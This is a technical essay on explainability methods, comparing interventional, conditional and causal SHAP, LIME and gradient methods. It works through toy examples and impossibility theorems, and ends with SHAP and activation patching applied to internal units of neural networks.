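There are good reasons to want a score other than 0, because an input that a model ignores may still be a proxy for one that it uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls this dispute the indirect influence debate. Redlining is the classic case, in which a lender that never looks at race can discriminate by looking at neighbourhood. If $x_1$ is the neighbourhood and $x_2$ is the applicant's race, interventional SHAP gives race a score of 0, which is true of the formula but could badly mislead an auditor. The conditional score is 0.2 because knowing the applicant's race makes it possible to predict the lender's decision much better.

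Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show the same effect in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no importance. Conditional SHAP gave it some importance, because it correlates with the other features, and gave those features less. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help detect a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature that its designers excluded, though they note that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies for such a feature.

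They argue, in the words of their title, that scores should be "true to the model" when people want to know about a particular model, and "true to the data" when they want to learn about the world that produced the data. They tested each claim with an experiment.

Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from a peer-to-peer lending site to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional or conditional SHAP score, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. As they recognise, this was inevitable for a model with linear log odds, because replacing a feature with its average changes the log odds by exactly its interventional score. The experiment is also hypothetical, since real applicants can't change their age. But it illustrates a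 flaw in the conditional ranking, which uses some of the ten changes on features that barely affect the model's prediction.

Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and can easily drop the one that affects the response. Conditional SHAP spreads credit back over the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP's did. But interventional SHAP also improved when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. These results support spreading credit when screening genes for further tests. They don't make a conditional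 score a measure of causation, because a gene that has no effect on the response gets credit in the same way if it correlates with one that does.

Conditional scores can also change when a redundant column is added, as Kumar and colleagues prove in general. Suppose we add a third column that is an exact copy of $x_2$, and the model ignores it too. Now $x_1$ arrives first only a third of the time, and then it adds 0.5. Otherwise $x_2$ or its copy has already raised the value to 0.9, and $x_1$ adds only 0.1. Its score falls from 0.3 to 0.233, and the two ignored columns get 0.133 each, or 0.267 between them. With more copies, the score of $x_1$ would keep falling towards 0.1, although it is the only input that the model uses. Interventional SHAP gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to every copy. An auditor who uses conditional scores therefore has to decide which columns count as separate features, and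 two auditors could reasonably decide differently.

Conditional scores are also difficult to estimate, because they require the distribution of the missing inputs for every possible set of known ones. Path-dependent TreeSHAP avoids this work, but Kumar and colleagues note that a tree contains no information about inputs it never tests. If a tree tested only $x_1$, the method would give $x_2$ a score of 0, even though it is intended to be conditional. If the tree needlessly tested $x_2$ first and then $x_1$ on both branches, the method would give 0.3 to $x_1$ and 0.2 to $x_2$. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), existing software for conditional importance over a whole dataset provides no confidence intervals with established coverage. The same paper grants that the interventional version has a "principled causal reading" and that much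 recent work has adopted it for that reason.

Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential choice in SHAP, and their recommendation that anyone who publishes scores name the value function they used seems right. The conditional score of 0.2 correctly measures how much $x_2$ helps someone guess the output. It is misleading only if a reader interprets it as an effect of $x_2$ on the output.

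### Causal Shapley values

Janzing's argument leaves out part of what people often mean by a cause. Suppose that $x_2$ is the season, $x_1$ is the temperature, and the model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature alone. Entering a different season into the model would not change the prediction. But if it had actually been summer instead of winter, the temperature would have been higher, and so would the prediction.

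In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) designed a version of SHAP that includes such effects. They use the same $do$ notation as Janzing and his co-authors, with $v(S)=E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$, but apply it to the features in the world instead of the entries in the form. Setting a feature changes everything it causes but leaves its own causes unchanged, so the scores depend on how the two inputs are causally connected.

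| Why the inputs agree | $v$ after setting $x_2$ to 1 | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A common cause drives both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The other values are the same in every row: 0.5 with nothing set, and 1 whenever $x_1$ is set to 1. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 makes $x_1$ equal 1 in 90 percent of cases, so the calculation is the same as for conditional SHAP. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, setting $x_2$ has no effect on $x_1$, so the result is the same as for interventional SHAP. Conditional SHAP gives $x_2$ a score of 0.2 in all four cases because it uses only the correlation, which is the same in each.

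Heskes and colleagues also split each score into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the prediction when the feature takes its value and the remaining features keep their previous distribution. The indirect part is the change due to the resulting shift in that distribution. When $x_2$ causes $x_1$, the 0.2 is entirely indirect and the 0.3 is entirely direct. Interventional SHAP includes only direct effects, so it assigns zero to a root cause that affects the prediction only through other inputs.

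Heskes and colleagues give a real example using bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared two days in 2012 with nearly the same temperature, 10 October (13 degrees) and 3 December (13.27 degrees). The model predicted about 6,100 rentals for the October day and 6,200 for the December one. Interventional SHAP explained both predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. Causal Shapley values explained the two predictions differently, because 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. Heskes and colleagues find this more natural, and they cite psychological work on how people compare events with what is normal. They had not yet tested whether users agree.

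Another variant, asymmetric Shapley values, uses only the orders in which causes arrive before their effects. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, then $x_2$ always arrives first and scores 0.4, leaving 0.1 for $x_1$. This favours root causes more strongly, but the scores can change when a causal link with no strength is added. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that computes exclusive or from two independent inputs. When the output is 1, each input scores ¼. If a user declares that $x_1$ precedes $x_2$, the asymmetric scores become 0 and ½, although the data and the model are unchanged.

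The conditional SHAP scores are the average of these asymmetric scores over the two possible causal directions. The asymmetric scores are 0.5 and 0 if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, and 0.1 and 0.4 if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, which average to the conditional scores of 0.3 and 0.2. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives this in general for two inputs and concludes that conditional SHAP amounts to assuming that correlated inputs cause each other. He considers this a fundamental flaw and recommends the interventional version. His conclusion is sound for anyone who reads the scores causally, but it is a weaker objection to Chen and colleagues' gene ranking, which uses the scores only to choose candidates for testing.

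Causal Shapley values require someone to supply causal knowledge. Heskes and colleagues reduce this burden by asking only for a partial order, such as "season before weather", and a judgement about whether features within a group share a hidden cause or affect each other. Kumar and colleagues, discussing the asymmetric variant, regard the dependence on prior knowledge as a serious limitation. Rozenfeld disagrees, arguing that a method without explicit causal assumptions will make implicit ones. *cc-Shapley* (2026) raises a more technical objection. Causal Shapley values explain the model's prediction instead of the real outcome, and the paper finds that, when some features act through others, these values behave inconsistently between problems where the features cause the outcome and problems where the outcome causes the features.

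The table above shows a more basic limit for someone interested in the model itself. In every row, the model outputs $x_1$ in the same single step. The score of $x_2$ changes from 0.2 to 0 because of a fact about whatever the inputs describe, such as the weather. Two analysts who disagreed about that fact would publish different explanations of the same model, and examining the model's internals or its input-output behavior could not settle which was right.

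### Inputs that never occur

Interventional SHAP avoids these causal assumptions by breaking the link between the inputs, so it has to query the model on combinations that are rare or impossible. To explain $(1,1)$, it sets $x_1$ to 1 and draws $x_2$ separately. Half the time this gives $(1,0)$, a combination that only 5 percent of the population has. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model that uses age and possession of a driving licence. Filling in those inputs separately can produce a ten-year-old with a licence. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which one column is the product of two others. Almost any value drawn independently for that column will differ from the product of the other two.

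This does no harm for the model $x_1$, because we know the formula and it holds everywhere. But a trained model's data would include no licensed ten-year-olds, so its output for them depends on how it happens to extrapolate. Interventional SHAP averages that output into the explanation of an ordinary driver. Slack and colleagues (2020), cited by Kumar and colleagues, showed that a dishonest developer can manipulate explanations that rest on such queries so that they mislead.

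The problem is clearest when the two inputs are always equal. The models $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$ then give the same output for every case that occurs. At $(1,1)$, interventional SHAP gives the inputs scores of 0.5 and 0 for the model $x_1$, but 0.25 and 0.25 for the product. The scores differ only because the models give different outputs at $(1,0)$, which never occurs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly proves that interventional SHAP is not guaranteed to be informative for continuous inputs that are always equal, because it depends on outputs away from the line $x_1=x_2$, where there are no data.

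Whether this counts as a defect depends on whether the two inputs could later disagree. If a new sensor made them disagree, the models $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$ would behave differently, and an engineer would want to know in advance which one was in use. If disagreement is logically impossible, as with a column that is computed from two others, the difference doesn't matter in practice to anyone who uses the model as intended.

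One remedy is to query the model only on realistic inputs. *RelShap* (2026) describes a method by Taufiq and colleagues that sets the known inputs, as interventional SHAP does, but keeps only completed inputs that a separate classifier judges to resemble the data. The explanation then depends on the quality of that classifier. Even with a perfect classifier, no method can always use only realistic inputs, give ignored inputs a score of 0, and share out the full prediction. Suppose again that the inputs always agree, and compare the models $f=x_1$ and $g=x_2$. Their outputs are identical on realistic inputs, so a method that uses only those inputs must give both models the same scores. If the method also gives ignored inputs 0, then $x_2$ must score 0 because $f$ ignores it, and $x_1$ must score 0 because $g$ ignores it, but the scores have to sum to 0.5. Taufiq's method drops the requirement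 that ignored inputs score 0. It would give $x_1$ and $x_2$ 0.25 each for both models, as conditional SHAP does.

Rozenfeld argues that unrealistic queries are a practical problem, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, while conditional SHAP is flawed in principle. More data would help when a combination of inputs is rare but not when it is impossible, and he leaves the remedy for impossible combinations to later work. Chen and colleagues instead try to redescribe the inputs as independent factors, because the two versions of SHAP then agree and the queries stay realistic. People who read the explanations may not notice the problem. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found explanations clearest when they came from a variant that draws every missing input separately, which produces even more impossible combinations than ordinary interventional SHAP.

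### Reading LIME's perturbations causally

Each of LIME's queries is also an intervention on the inputs. For the model $x_1$ at $(1,1)$, if switching an input off means setting it to 0, the surrogate can match the model exactly. An unpenalised fit then gives $x_1$ a coefficient of 1 and $x_2$ a coefficient of 0, whatever the kernel. These coefficients are the amounts by which the output drops when each input is switched off. If LIME instead replaces a switched-off input with a random draw from the data, and weights each perturbed copy only by which inputs are off, the coefficients are 0.5 and 0 apart from sampling noise, the same as the interventional SHAP scores.

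However, the causal reading is less secure than for interventional SHAP, because a LIME coefficient comes from a fitted line rather than from directly comparing runs that differ in one input. Sarpong and Commey identify the distribution of the altered copies as the main hidden choice in LIME, comparable to the value function in SHAP. Suppose a model outputs $x_1^2$ and ignores $x_2$, and an analyst generates realistic copies from data in which $x_2$ is always close to $x_1^2$. A linear surrogate can't reproduce the square of $x_1$, but it can use $x_2$ as a substitute, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on the ignored input. The coefficient is therefore wrong as a measure of effect, even though every query was an intervention. LIME usually switches parts off at random, regardless of how they occur together, which prevents this error but sends the model many inputs that it would never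 otherwise receive.

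## Predicting what happens when an input changes: what the theorems rule out

An interventional SHAP score is an average of input effects, so we might expect it to help people predict the effect of a given change. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would have led to a better result. The answer depends only on the model function, so the limits on inferring internal steps from outputs don't apply.

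SHAP can give an input a score of zero even when it is the model's only input and completely determines the output. For example, a model might output its input unchanged, with the input equally often 0, 1 or 2. With only one input, the SHAP score is the output minus the average output, which is $1-1=0$ when the input is 1. SHAP compares the output at 1 with the outputs at 0, 1 and 2, and the differences of 1, 0 and −1 cancel.

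Other models get the same score for quite different behaviour:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | SHAP score at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Reverses the input | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Peaks at 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first three models also share the same prediction and the same average output, so nobody could use those numbers to predict whether raising the input to 2 would raise the output, lower it, or leave it unchanged. In the last row, the score is positive, but raising the input lowers the output.

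LIME can fail here in the same way. Suppose it treats the three values as categories and draws replacements from the data. For the model that returns its input unchanged, altered copies that keep the value 1 produce an output of 1. The other copies have the value 0 or 2, and their outputs also average 1, so the fitted coefficient is 0.

In a 2021 study in *Nature*, Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to decide which eligibility rules a cancer trial could relax. They took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites this as an example of an inference that SHAP cannot guarantee.

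### Why the scores can do no better than guessing

Their theorems, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, cover every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for local accuracy, the requirement that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. To define linearity, Bilodeau and colleagues consider models that add up separate functions of single inputs, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$. A linear method gives input $j$ the attribution it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. For such models, the two properties together leave only one possible attribution:

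$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-E[f_j(X_j)].$$

Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP does not, because it can give credit to an input the model ignores, and this formula requires that credit to be 0. LIME isn't complete. The theorems therefore don't apply to conditional SHAP or LIME.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat prediction as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how the output depends on one input within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. The null hypothesis might be that raising the input raises the output, and the alternative that it lowers the output. The user applies some rule to the attributions to decide whether to reject the null. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of keeping the null across all models where the null is true, and its sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting the null across all models where the alternative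 is true.

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a fair coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of ½ each. A user who always rejects the null hypothesis has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The sum of specificity and sensitivity is 1 for every guesser, and by the main theorem, no rule based on complete and linear attributions can exceed that sum.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that some of the baseline data lies outside the range that interests the user, and a single training example there is enough. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that show either behaviour within the range and follow a few straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks easily satisfy the second assumption.

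The proof relies on being able to change a model outside the range the user is asking about. Suppose an input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 4, and the user wants to know what happens near 1. A rising model outputs $x$ up to $x=2$, then continues in a straight line with slope $c$. Its average output is $1.5+c/2$, so its score at 1 is $1-(1.5+c/2)=-0.5-c/2$. A falling model outputs $2-x$ up to $x=2$, then continues with slope $c$, so its score at 1 is $0.5-c/2$. We can give either model any score at 1 by choosing $c$.

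| Score at 1 | Slope beyond 2, rising model | Slope beyond 2, falling model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 |

Both models in each row have the same score, the same prediction of 1 and the same average output, but raising the input slightly has opposite effects on their outputs. A rule that uses only the scores must treat the two models alike, so any change that raises its specificity lowers its sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in general that a rich class of models contains one for every combination of local behaviour and attribution.

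Prior knowledge about the model can make the inference possible again. With slope 1 beyond 2, the rising model is $f(x)=x$. Its score at 1 is −1 because 1 is below the average of 2. A user who knew the model was linear could divide −1 by $1-2$ to recover the slope of 1. This works for any linear model unless the input equals its average, as in the first example.

Although no query could distinguish circuits A and B, a single run at 1.1 is enough to tell the rising model from the falling one. SHAP may make such a run, but it averages the result with many others.

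Considering only a narrower range of input changes doesn't help SHAP, because its scores still depend on distant baseline values. The model's gradient, its rate of change at the current input, doesn't depend on those values. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to an input, provided the changes are small enough.

### Tests on trained networks

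Bilodeau and colleagues then tested whether networks trained on real data behave better than the theorem guarantees. They used three image datasets and five tabular datasets on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone. For each dataset, they trained 10 networks from different random starts and explained 20 test examples. They varied one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, recorded the outputs, and checked whether the attributions could predict the results of two tests.

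The first test concerned recourse, which means finding a change that would improve a person's result. An attribution above a threshold counted as a prediction that the output was higher on average when the input went up than when it went down. The second test was for inputs to which the output was unusually sensitive, in the top fifth by variance, and its rule used the attribution's size without its sign. Bilodeau and colleagues tried 40 thresholds and plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms.

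SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Gradients, an averaged version of them called SmoothGrad, and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks but not on others. On images, no method did noticeably better than guessing. The networks themselves were reasonably accurate, averaging between 80 and 100 percent on the seven classification datasets.

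The recourse test can make SHAP look less informative than it is. In a linear model where raising an input always raises the output, the SHAP score is positive when the input is above its average and negative when it is below, so a rule based on the sign would be wrong for about half of the examples. Dividing the score by the input's difference from its average, as before, would still recover the weight. The near-chance results are strong evidence against the common reading that a positive score means raising the input will raise the output, but weaker evidence that no other reading would work on these networks. The theorem also covers other readings, because it allows the rule to depend on the input and the baseline, but it is a worst-case result.

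### Querying the model for the task at hand

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. Their example is a test of whether a model responds to an input at all. The user draws $n$ random values from the range of interest and reports a dependence if any of them changes the output enough. A model that ignores the input can never fail this test, so the specificity is 1. The sensitivity is

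$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that matters, $\delta$ is the length of the range, and $L$ is a limit on how fast the output can change. Without a limit of this kind, the model could have a spike so narrow that the random values would almost certainly miss it. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, each query has a 40 percent chance of finding a dependence, so five queries find it with a probability of 92 percent.

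The number of model evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels covered by a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. SHAP can also take many evaluations. For tabular data, they computed each SHAP explanation from 100 background examples and 500 subsets of inputs, which can mean up to 50,000 evaluations. The impossibility theorem still applies to SHAP even when the model's outputs cannot change faster than the limit $L$.

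### Explanations that narrow down the possible models

The linear model example suggests that a score's usefulness depends on what the user already knows. Günther and colleagues built a general theory around this idea in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (which first appeared in August 2025 as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*).

They start with a class of functions that the user considers possible. Learning the prediction at $x_0$ rules out every function that gives a different output there. Learning the explanation may rule out more. An explanation is informative if it reduces the Rademacher complexity of the functions that remain, which measures how well a class can fit random labels:

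$$R_n(\mathcal F)=E\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right].$$

To compute the complexity of a function class $\mathcal F$, we draw $n$ inputs at random, toss a coin to label each one $+1$ or $-1$, and find the function in $\mathcal F$ whose outputs best match the labels. If outputs must lie between $-1$ and $1$, a class that can match any labels has a complexity of 1, and a class with only one function has a complexity of 0.

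This requires an explanation to do more than rule something out. A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. Reporting a gradient of 0 rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly at $x_0$, and removing those trees doesn't reduce the complexity. Repeating the prediction as its own explanation is perfectly faithful to the model but rules out nothing.

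Whether SHAP is informative for decision trees depends on how deep the trees can be. Suppose a model has one input, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and its outputs lie between −1 and 1. At 0.1 the model outputs 1 and the SHAP score is 0.5, so the average output must be 0.5. If the model is a tree with a single test, it must switch to a second output somewhere between 0.1 and 0.75, and that output must be at most about 0.44 to bring the average down to 0.5. The output at 0.9 is therefore at most about 0.44, whereas without the score it could have been 1. But if the tree can have any depth, the score doesn't limit the output at 0.9, because a tiny leaf there can have any output and the other leaves can keep the average at 0.5.

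Günther and colleagues prove that, for trees with any number of continuous inputs, interventional SHAP scores are uninformative if the tree can be arbitrarily deep but can become informative if its depth is limited. The scores at $x_0$ depend on the model's overall average and on its outputs at points that share at least one input value with $x_0$ (with two inputs, a cross through $x_0$). Randomly drawn data points almost never share an exact value with $x_0$, so a deep tree can put each one in its own small leaf, fit any labels and still have the required scores. A tree with at most $K$ tests on any path has at most $2^K$ leaves. If it needs all of them to fit the labels, it has too little freedom left to match the required average as well, and the score becomes informative.

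Günther and colleagues prove a more surprising result for additive models, which add up a separate function of each input. Interventional SHAP correctly gives each function's contribution relative to its average, but the scores are still uninformative if each function can be a tree of any depth. The user learns exactly what income contributed at its current value, but this puts no useful limit on what it would contribute at a higher one.

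There are two ways to make explanations more informative without assuming that the whole model is simple. One is to guarantee that the explanation changes slowly near $x_0$. Suppose a model has one input, its gradient at $x_0$ is 3, and within a distance of 0.5 the gradient changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Raising the input by 0.5 must then raise the output by 1.5, give or take 0.25. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients with this kind of guarantee are informative for all differentiable functions with bounded gradients. Bounding the size of the gradients alone would not be enough, because the gradient could still change abruptly just beyond $x_0$.

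The other way is to make a claim about a whole region. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 30,000 and debt below 5,000", that covers the explained case and others with mostly the same label. If every case covered by the rule gets the same label, the anchor is informative even for trees of unlimited depth. A counterfactual explanation that identifies the nearest input with a different label is also informative for such trees, because every closer input must have the original label. In practice, search algorithms usually return a nearby input with a different label but can't guarantee that it is the nearest.

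For trees of unlimited depth, however, an anchor that holds for 99 percent of the cases it covers counts as uninformative under this definition, because the tree could always place the random test cases among the exceptions. "Uninformative" here means that the explanation doesn't reduce the class's ability to fit arbitrary labels. The anchor is still useful for forecasting, since a user who drew a new case at random from those covered by the rule would correctly predict its label 99 percent of the time. Günther and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody can deduce anything tangible from current explanations unless the developer guarantees a simple model or a stable explanation. Their doubts about using such explanations for audits and high-risk decisions, including under the right to explanation in the EU's AI Act, are more persuasive, because there the case in dispute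 could be a rare exception.

### LIME and the width of its neighbourhood

LIME fits its surrogate near the input, so it might seem better suited to predicting small changes. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what it does in the simplest case, a linear model of tabular data. LIME's version for tables divides each column into bins, by default four with equal numbers of training examples. An input counts as switched on in an altered copy if its new value falls in the same bin as the original. For the model $f(x)=\sum_j a_jx_j+b$ and a large number of copies, the coefficient of input $j$ is

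$$\beta_j=a_j\cdot\frac{-\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weighted share of copies in the same bin, and $\theta_j$ depends on the edges of the bin and the width of the proximity kernel. The fraction equals the weighted average of $x_j$ inside the bin minus its weighted average outside.

When the model is linear, LIME recovers each weight up to a scaling factor, and an input that the model ignores gets a coefficient of 0, apart from sampling noise. But the scaling factor differs between inputs. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the model $10x_1-10x_2$, with eight further inputs that the model ignored. With a kernel width of 1, the first two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two weights are equal in size. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished but the first did not.

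Their formula shows how this happens. Suppose that a column follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the explained value is 0.5, in the bin from 0 to 0.67. If the model's weight is 1, the coefficient depends on the kernel width as follows:

| Kernel width | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.11 |
| 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| Very large | 0.43 |

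A wide kernel gives weight to copies from the whole distribution, so the average outside the bin is lower than the average inside. A narrow kernel concentrates the weight around 0.5, which is above the middle of the bin, so the outside average is higher. At a width of about 0.69, the two averages are equal and the coefficient is 0 however large the model's weight is, while at smaller widths the coefficient has the wrong sign.

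The default software is less sensitive than this. It measures proximity by counting how many inputs have moved to another bin, not by how far they have moved. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*) derived a general formula for this version. The width cancels out of the formula for a linear model but may not for other models, and they showed that coefficients can still become zero at certain widths. The default width for $d$ inputs is $\sqrt{0.75d}$, or about 2.7 for ten inputs, whatever the model. They also found misleading artefacts when LIME explains decision trees.

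Even a coefficient with the right sign measures something different from what a user is likely to want to know. The surrogate treats all values within a bin alike, so it predicts no change if the input moves from 0.1 to 0.6. The coefficient measures the effect of leaving the bin, averaged over moves up and moves down. This is why the model that copies its input got a coefficient of 0 at the start of this section.

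Bilodeau and colleagues tested a version of LIME without bins, which fitted a linear model to random points drawn close to the input. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a proof by Agarwal and colleagues that this version gives explanations close to those of gradient methods, which is consistent with LIME and gradient methods both doing well on some tabular tasks. Those results don't automatically apply to LIME's default software for tables, which uses bins.

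*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* describes LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and five other methods as local approximations of the model that differ only in the neighbourhood they cover and how they measure error. On this view, users should choose a neighbourhood that matches the input change they want to predict. This is evidently not easy in practice, since Knab and colleagues say one of LIME's main problems is that its explanations aren't specific enough to the input.

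### How much the theorems say about typical models

The theorems account for every function in a class, including counterexamples that training may rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that there are uncountably many counterexamples, but this is little evidence of how common they are in practice, because an uncountable set of models can have probability zero.

They also offer a result about averages for models of the form $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the prediction being explained is at $x=1$. They conclude that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in 25 to 50 percent of these models if the baseline average of $x^n$ is between ½ and 1. For example, if $n=2$, the baseline inputs average 0 and their squares average 0.75, then the attribution is $0.25a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$. The signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and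 4, which happens 31 percent of the time.

But the 25 percent minimum depends on a condition missing from the proposition. If the inputs average 0.8 and their squares average 0.7, the attribution is $0.3a-0.2$, and the signs differ only 6 percent of the time. Serious errors can occur in very simple models, but how often they occur depends heavily on the baseline.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can help people predict the effects of input changes, as they did in Wang and Yin's study. This is consistent with the theorems, which don't rule out that scores work well for particular models. Günther and colleagues also mention accurate image classifiers whose gradients change only slowly, so the conditions under which gradients are informative may be realistic even for complex tasks. They don't know how slowly the gradients would have to change for an explanation to be useful in practice.

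A user who relies on scores to predict changes therefore needs some reason to think the model is simple enough in the relevant range. Checking a specific change doesn't require this assumption. If the rejected applicant asks what would have happened with an income of 40,000 instead of 30,000, the lender can enter 40,000, leave the rest of the application unchanged and run the model once.

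## SHAP applied inside a language model

The scores in the previous sections were for a model's inputs. A researcher with access to a network's internal values can instead use SHAP to divide a prediction among them, and those scores depend on more than the model function. In the October 2026 preprint *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed applied SHAP to features inside a small language model, then changed those features to see whether the scores predicted the effects.

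### Internal values as players

We can apply SHAP inside a network by splitting the network in two at a hidden layer. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) writes this split as $F(x)=G(H(x))$, where $H$ computes the hidden layer's values and $G$ is the rest of the network. SHAP then explains $G$, with the hidden values as the players. We compute $v(S)$ by keeping the values in $S$ from the run being explained, taking the others from a run on a different input, and applying $G$ to the combined values.

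This is activation patching applied to several values at once, so every $v(S)$ is the result of an internal intervention. The argument that a method based on outputs can't separate circuits A and B no longer applies, because the last step of A adds $p$ and $q$, while the last step of B multiplies $x_1$ by $s$. This table explains the output at $(1,1,1)$, using replacement values from the run on $(0,0,0)$.

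| Values kept from the run on $(1,1,1)$ | Output of A, with players $p$ and $q$ | Output of B, with players $x_1$ and $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First player only | 1 | 0 |
| Second player only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley values | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

In A, each player adds 1 whenever it arrives. In B, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 2, so each player averages 1 over the two orders. The middle rows of the table show that with one part missing, A still works at half strength and B doesn't work at all, but averaging removes this difference. A reader who sees only $(1,1)$ can't tell whether the circuit adds its parts or multiplies them.

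The scores can depend on where the replacement values come from. If the values come from the run on $(0,1,1)$, A's scores are still $(1,1)$, but B's become $(2,0)$, because $s$ is 2 in both runs and only $x_1$ differs. This distinguishes the two circuits, but a circuit that added two parts would also score $(2,0)$ if the first part rose from 0 to 2 and the second stayed the same.

Comparing individual patches with a joint patch is more informative. Starting from the full run on $(1,1,1)$, replacing either $p$ or $q$ with 0 lowers A's output by 1, and replacing both lowers it by 2. In B, replacing either or both lowers the output by 2. The individual effects add up to the joint effect in A but to twice the joint effect in B, so B's parts interact. This comparison doesn't work with Shapley values, because they always add up to the joint effect.

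### Earlier scores for internal units

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used the filters of an image-recognition network as players. A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern at different positions in the image. The payoff was the network's overall accuracy instead of a single prediction. To remove a filter, they fixed its output at its average over a set of images. They estimated the scores by removing filters in random orders. To save time, they ended each pass once the network had stopped working and concentrated on filters that might be among the top 100.

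"Neuron Shapley" scored the filters of Inception-v3, a network with 17,216 filters that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Removing the ten filters with the highest scores lowered the network's accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The network therefore needs the high-scoring filters, which input attribution could not have identified because it scores only inputs.

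Ghorbani and Zou say that their method takes interactions into account, and give the example of two neurons that help if both are present or both are absent and do harm if only one is present. Suppose the accuracy is 1 in the first two cases and 0 otherwise. Adding the first neuron lowers the accuracy by 1 and adding the second raises it by 1, so each neuron scores 0 when averaged over the two orders. Two neurons that did nothing would also score 0, although removing just one of the neurons in the example would cut the accuracy from 1 to 0. The formula uses all four combinations, but the scores don't show how the neurons interact.

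Integrated gradients, the method that averages rates of change along a path from a baseline, has a version for hidden units too. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden unit $y$ as the part of the attribution that passes through it:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x)=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

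Here $x'$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The first derivative in the integral measures how the output responds to the unit, and the second measures how the unit responds to input $i$. A layer's conductances sum to the change in the output. With a baseline of zero, the conductances at $(1,1,1)$ are $(1,1)$ for both circuits A and B, the same as the Shapley values.

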